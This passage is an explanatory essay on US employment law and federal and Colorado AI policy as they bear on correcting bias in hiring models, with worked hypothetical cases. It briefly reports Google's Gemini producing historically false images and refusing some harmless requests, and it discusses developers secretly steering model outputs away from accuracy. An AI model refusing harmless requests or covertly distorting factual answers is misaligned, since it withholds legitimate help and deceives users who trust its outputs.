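The firm in Case A could get this kind of evidence from a blind review of its old applications, which would show that a third of the rejected women were qualified. Correcting those women's labels would hardly raise the issue in *Ricci* anyway, as long as the reviewers would correct a man's label on the same grounds. In Case B, the firm would have a sound reason for its 25-point gap, so it would lack the evidence *Ricci* requires. *Ricci* was about race, but the Office of Legal Counsel cites a 2011 appeals court decision that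 extended its reasoning to sex.

The Court left employers more freedom before a test takes place, when they may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Training a model looks more like designing a test than discarding results, since no applicant has yet earned a place. But Title VII also forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If the firm's software counts as a test, separate cut-offs for men and women are illegal.

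It is less clear how that ban applies to reweighing. The firm would apply one formula to everybody, which helps its case. But it would have built that formula by weighting rows differently by sex to raise women's scores, and a court might see that as an adjustment made earlier in the process.

In its June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel went further than *Ricci* and argued that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, a firm that trained 100 equally accurate models and picked the one with the smallest racial gap might be breaking the law. That view is hard to reconcile with the third stage of a disparate impact claim, where Congress made employers liable for refusing a less discriminatory alternative.

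The opinion also lowers the employer's burden at the second stage, where an employer would only have to show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Duke Power had argued that its requirements would improve the quality of its workforce, which might well have met that test. The Office prefers to see disparate impact as a way of exposing hidden intent. There were grounds for suspicion in *Griggs*, since Duke Power had introduced its testing requirement on the day Title VII took effect, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent.

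The opinion shows how the government is likely to act, but the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that it neither amends Title VII nor binds the courts. Its constitutional argument applies most strongly to race, because courts review official distinctions by race more strictly than those by sex.

### How federal policy changed

In April 2024 the federal government still treated unrepresentative data and historical bias as parts of one problem. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, joined the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and other agencies in a statement on automated systems. The agencies warned that "unrepresentative or imbalanced datasets" and datasets that "incorporate historical bias" could skew results and lead to unlawful discrimination. They did not discuss what a company should do when a representative dataset contains historical bias, as in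 Case B.

A year later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. Its main argument resembles Justice Scalia's in *Ricci*, where he wrote that these rules often require employers to base decisions on racial outcomes. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the doctrine remains part of Title VII, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

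Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard, according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. The order also told the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. It named Colorado's AI law as one that could "force AI models to produce false results".

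In July 2026 the FTC proposed a statement on the accuracy of AI systems, and in August it adopted one on disparate impact.

The August document, *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, ends the FTC's use of disparate impact in any context. The FTC now reads the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as banning only intentional discrimination by lenders. The statement applies equally to Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and which the agency had used since 2022 against car dealers accused of overcharging Black and Latino customers. The FTC also agreed to relax some obligations from its earlier settlements with dealers.

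The FTC's reasons apply to data as well as enforcement. It argues that almost any policy affects groups differently, that a disparity may reflect conditions outside the institution accused of causing it, and that the only reliable way for a business to avoid claims is to balance its results by race. The point about outside causes fits Case B well, where the schools rather than the firm created the gap, but not Case A, where the managers caused the gap and the firm's own records would not show this.

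The FTC replies that the law against intentional discrimination can deal with such managers because courts have long experience detecting false excuses. That law may work against a manager whose emails reveal his motive, but it works less well against software trained on the decisions of several managers, none of whom intended to rate women lower.

The direct effect on hiring is small because the FTC does not enforce Title VII. In *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, the advocacy group Free Press sees a link with the July proposal, which it describes as pressure on AI companies not to remedy bias.

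### The FTC's argument about accuracy

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 7 July. The public comment period closed on 31 July, and at the end of August the journal still listed the statement as a proposal. A policy statement announces how an agency intends to use powers it already has. If the FTC adopts this one, it will still have to prove in each case that a company broke Section 5.

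The reasoning starts from what customers expect. According to *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the FTC believes AI companies have told the public, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems faithfully pursue users' objectives. Customers therefore expect a system to aim at truthful answers, within the limits of the technology. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the FTC also accepts that users of a chatbot may expect it to balance accuracy with brevity, clarity and relevance. Users can also ask for fiction.

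Under the usual legal test, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. The FTC thinks that secretly steering a system towards goals users did not ask for and would not expect probably meets this test. Customers may be paying for a product that doesn't work as advertised, and many will not notice. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* reports that the agency cites data suggesting that, more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them.

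Steering is intentional, unlike ordinary error. A chatbot that invents a court case because of technical limitations does not by itself raise a Section 5 concern, but its maker could still break the law by misstating how often this happens. The FTC's example of steering is a company that secretly trains a model to distort answers to factual questions "to correct what the developer believes are 'historical injustices' in the facts".

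A company can avoid the charge by telling customers that its system puts some other goal ahead of accuracy, since they are then not misled when it does. The FTC wants such notices to be prominent and persistent enough to change what people expect. A line in the terms of service, or a single notice that later advertising contradicts, may not be enough. The notice may also have to reach the people a business uses the system on, such as its employees and presumably job applicants.

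The FTC (2026) argues that a company that secretly alters its outputs to satisfy a state law still deceives its customers, so the state law is no defence. If a state law requires the deception, the FTC considers that law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", which means that federal law overrides it where the two conflict, even though Congress did not expressly displace it.

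### Colorado's two laws

Colorado was the first state to pass a broad law on discrimination by AI. SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". Developers also had to document how they had examined their data sources for suitability and possible biases, and how they had addressed those biases. These duties were similar to those in Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, though SB 24-205 had no general rule that training data be representative.

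The law never took effect. Legislators first moved its start from February to June 2026 and then replaced it with SB 26-189, which applies from January 2027. Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the law at the centre of the federal campaign had already been replaced when the FTC published its proposal. The new law drops the general duty of care and relies more on disclosure. Developers must document their systems for the businesses that use them, and those businesses must notify the people affected.

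The FTC also objects to the new version. It argues that SB 26-189 could make AI companies liable for discrimination that results from how customers use their products. To reduce that risk, a developer might adjust its system's outputs to keep group differences small, and customers who expected the most accurate prediction would unknowingly get a less accurate one.

The original law gave this argument less support than Executive Order 14365 suggests. It defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact. In Case B, the firm could lawfully require a licence that the job needs, so it could have left its estimates unchanged. The definition also excluded using a system to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, which allowed some corrections without requiring any. In Case A, the law would have pushed the firm to fix its labels,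 which would have made the output more accurate.

A cautious developer might still have corrected more than the law required, because it could not be sure how a court would judge each disparity. This is the more serious version of the FTC's concern, and it also appears throughout *Ricci*. But this argument about incentives doesn't show that the statute *required* anyone to produce a false output.

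The case for preemption is weaker still if a company can obey both laws. *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that under the FTC's own proposal a company could do so by telling users, clearly and repeatedly, that its system puts compliance with state law ahead of the accuracy they would otherwise expect. The FTC could answer that federal law may also preempt a state law that obstructs its purpose, and that heavy liability makes hidden adjustments more likely. Arnold & Porter expects this point to be contested.

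The FTC's two documents are also in some tension. In August the agency rejected its earlier discrimination claims under Section 5, reasoning that Congress does not grant sweeping powers in vague words, and added that the August statement preempts no state law. Yet in July it had cited the same short provision as a reason to override state laws on AI. The FTC can fairly reply that deception is the traditional core of Section 5, whereas discrimination was a recent addition. That reply supports its power to sue a company that misleads customers, but gives weaker support for displacing a state's civil rights law.

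### Objections to the proposal

Most published comments from advocacy groups oppose the proposal, for different reasons. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw it. The digital rights group EFF (2026) made the same request jointly with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future.

Part of the dispute is about what "accurate" means. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, asks whether an accurate model is one that faithfully reflects its training data, however skewed, or one whose training data reflect reality as closely as possible. In the firm's Case A, a correction moves the model away from its training data and towards reality, making it less accurate in the first sense and more accurate in the second. In Case B, the training data match reality, so a correction moves the model away from both.

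The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which represents low-income consumers, accuses the FTC in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* of claiming that any attempt to remove bias makes a system less accurate. NCLC is right that this general claim would be false, as Case A shows, but the FTC's reasoning doesn't depend on it. A developer who corrects wrong labels is pursuing the goal that users expect, not steering the system away from it. The greater risk is that a developer who can't tell Case A from Case B, and who fears an investigation, will leave both files alone, which would harm the women in Case A.

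The State Attorneys General (2026) share the FTC's concern about inaccurate AI but reject what they see as its premise, that a model's outputs are naturally neutral and reliable. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by another law firm, ZwillGen, similarly argues that the FTC misunderstands how companies build these systems. A language model first learns to continue text from a huge collection of documents, good and bad. Developers then train it further to answer questions usefully and refuse dangerous requests. This further training does not distort an earlier version whose outputs were simply true, because no such version existed.

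The same is true of the simpler models that businesses use to score people. Someone has to choose which variable to predict. The health algorithm accurately predicted patients' costs but badly understated how sick Black patients were. If its maker had advertised the score as a measure of medical need, the claim would have been misleading even though nobody had steered the algorithm for ideological reasons.

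EFF and its partners also object that the proposal would have a government agency judge which AI outputs are accurate enough. They regard this as a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before publication, and think compulsory disclaimers make it worse. They warn of "jawboning", where officials use vague threats to make companies change what they publish without issuing an order that a court could review. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, points out that people use AI to create art, satire and comment on public affairs.

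These objections are strongest for chatbots and image generators, where people ask about disputed subjects and may not want a literal answer. They are weaker for hiring software. A vendor that sells a number as the probability that an applicant holds a licence is making a factual claim about its product, and the US Constitution does not protect misleading commercial claims. Checking whether the claim is true requires the licensing register but no political judgment.

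Opposition does not strictly follow party lines. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees with the FTC that state laws such as Colorado's threaten free speech by forcing companies to modify their models. But it urges the agency to interpret its own Section 5 authority narrowly, since a future commission could use a broad reading for other ends. It would rather educate users about the limits of AI.

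The best answer to the critics is a narrower version of the proposal. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) defends the proposal's central idea but criticises other parts for departing from the FTC's usual analysis. People who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if its designers gave it objectives materially different from the ones they reasonably expect.

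This principle survives most of the objections. It compares a company's claims with its design, so it doesn't depend on uncorrected outputs being neutral. It applies equally to vendors that secretly favour women, men or applicants sent by their business partners. It leaves companies free to correct for past injustice if they say so. But it gives no reason to single out "ideological" goals, or to treat a state's discrimination law as a cause of deception when an honest notice would satisfy both governments.

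### The Gemini images and federal purchasing

The best-known example of a correction that produced false outputs is Google's Gemini image generator. In February 2024, users asked it for images of historical people, such as German soldiers in 1943, and received pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Google stopped the system from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, said the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The system had also begun to refuse some harmless requests.

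Google tuned Gemini because image generators learn from internet pictures, which over-represent some groups, and can exaggerate the patterns in those pictures. Raghavan noted that people all over the world use Gemini, and that someone who asks for a picture of football players may want to see a range of people. Google's error was to apply the same correction to requests with very different reference populations.

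Almost anyone would call the pictures of German soldiers in 1943 inaccurate, because the makeup of that population is a matter of historical record. A request for a picture of "a chief executive" doesn't specify a country or year. If the reference population is the chief executives of the 500 largest American companies in 2018, about one picture in 20 should show a woman. If it is everyone who runs a business anywhere, the share will be higher. A school that wants a poster to encourage its pupils may not want a statistical sample of any population. People can at least agree to compare the hiring records with the firm's applicants, even if they then argue about what to do next. They disagree about what to compare the pictures of chief executives with, so each side can call the other's picture biased.

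President Trump used the episode to justify Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, which criticizes a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. The order allows federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

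The White House budget office issued guidance on the order in December 2025. It requires agencies to put the principles into their contracts and to obtain enough information from vendors to check compliance, such as documentation of the model and its acceptable uses. Users must also have a way to report outputs that break the principles. The rules apply to what the government buys, so a company that doesn't want federal customers can ignore them. They would not apply to the firm's software, which scores applications and is not a language model.

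Truth-seeking settles the case of the German soldiers. It helps much less with the chief executive, because historical accuracy can't determine which population the output should reflect when the user hasn't mentioned one. Neutrality can't determine this either, because a developer has to either accept the mix of people in the internet data or pick another. The exception for judgments that users can readily see is more practical, and it resembles the FTC's disclosure route. A system could state which population it has assumed or ask the user which one to use.

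The order uses "unbiased" in nearly the opposite sense to the European drafts. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to take steps against any bias they find that is likely to lead to prohibited discrimination. The American order may require developers who deliberately build such steps into a language model to show that the steps aren't ideological judgments. A company that sells in both markets can probably satisfy both sets of rules by correcting only demonstrable errors and documenting everything else, but it can't assume that "unbiased" means the same thing in its European and American contracts.

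### What the firm's score claims to be

Whether the corrected scores are false depends on what the firm says they measure. In Case A, a man and a woman each had an 80% chance of being qualified. Reweighing raised her score from 40% to 57% and lowered his from 80% to 73%, which reduced the total error from 40 points to 30 but made his score inaccurate too. Correcting the 100 wrong labels individually would give both applicants a score of 80%.

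So a corrected score in Case A more accurately reflects who can do the job. It would be less accurate only if the firm presented it as a forecast of whom its managers would have hired, and few customers would pay for such a forecast. A vendor that knew about the managers' errors and sold the uncorrected model as a measure of ability would have the more misleading product. The FTC's distinction between steering and technical limitations would not excuse the vendor, because the agency also pursues false claims about how well a system works.

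In Case B, the answer changes with the claim.

| What the score claims to show | Score from the original file | Score from the reweighed file |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the applicant holds the licence today | Accurate | Too high for women, too low for men |
| Chance that the applicant could earn the licence with training | Unknown, because the file has no record of this | Unknown, for the same reason |
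| Order in which a recruiter should contact applicants | A policy, which leaves women's chances low | A policy, which raises women's chances |

The federal objection succeeds in the top row. A woman whose true chance of holding the licence is 40% gets a score of 57% after reweighing. If the firm tells its recruiters that this score is her chance of being licensed, it is telling them something false, however good its reasons. The middle row covers a claim that supporters of correction often have in mind, that the women shut out by the schools have as much potential as the men. This may well be true, but reweighing data on who holds a licence does not measure potential. To measure it, the firm would need records of people who had taken the course.

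The bottom row describes a decision about whom to favour, which cannot be accurate or inaccurate. The firm can avoid deceiving anyone by calling the number an interview priority and explaining that it has raised women's scores to offset past exclusion. But a man suing under Title VII could use that explanation as evidence that the firm adjusted scores by sex. The explanation that protects the firm from the FTC could therefore expose it, or its customer, to a discrimination claim. If the firm hid the adjustment to avoid such a claim, it would be engaging in the deception the FTC wants to stop.

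A vendor can avoid this problem by reporting the unadjusted chance of holding the licence and leaving its customers to address the shortage of licensed women in other ways. Customers could advertise the job more widely, pay for training open to everyone, or, as *Griggs* required of Duke Power, check whether the work needs the licence at all.
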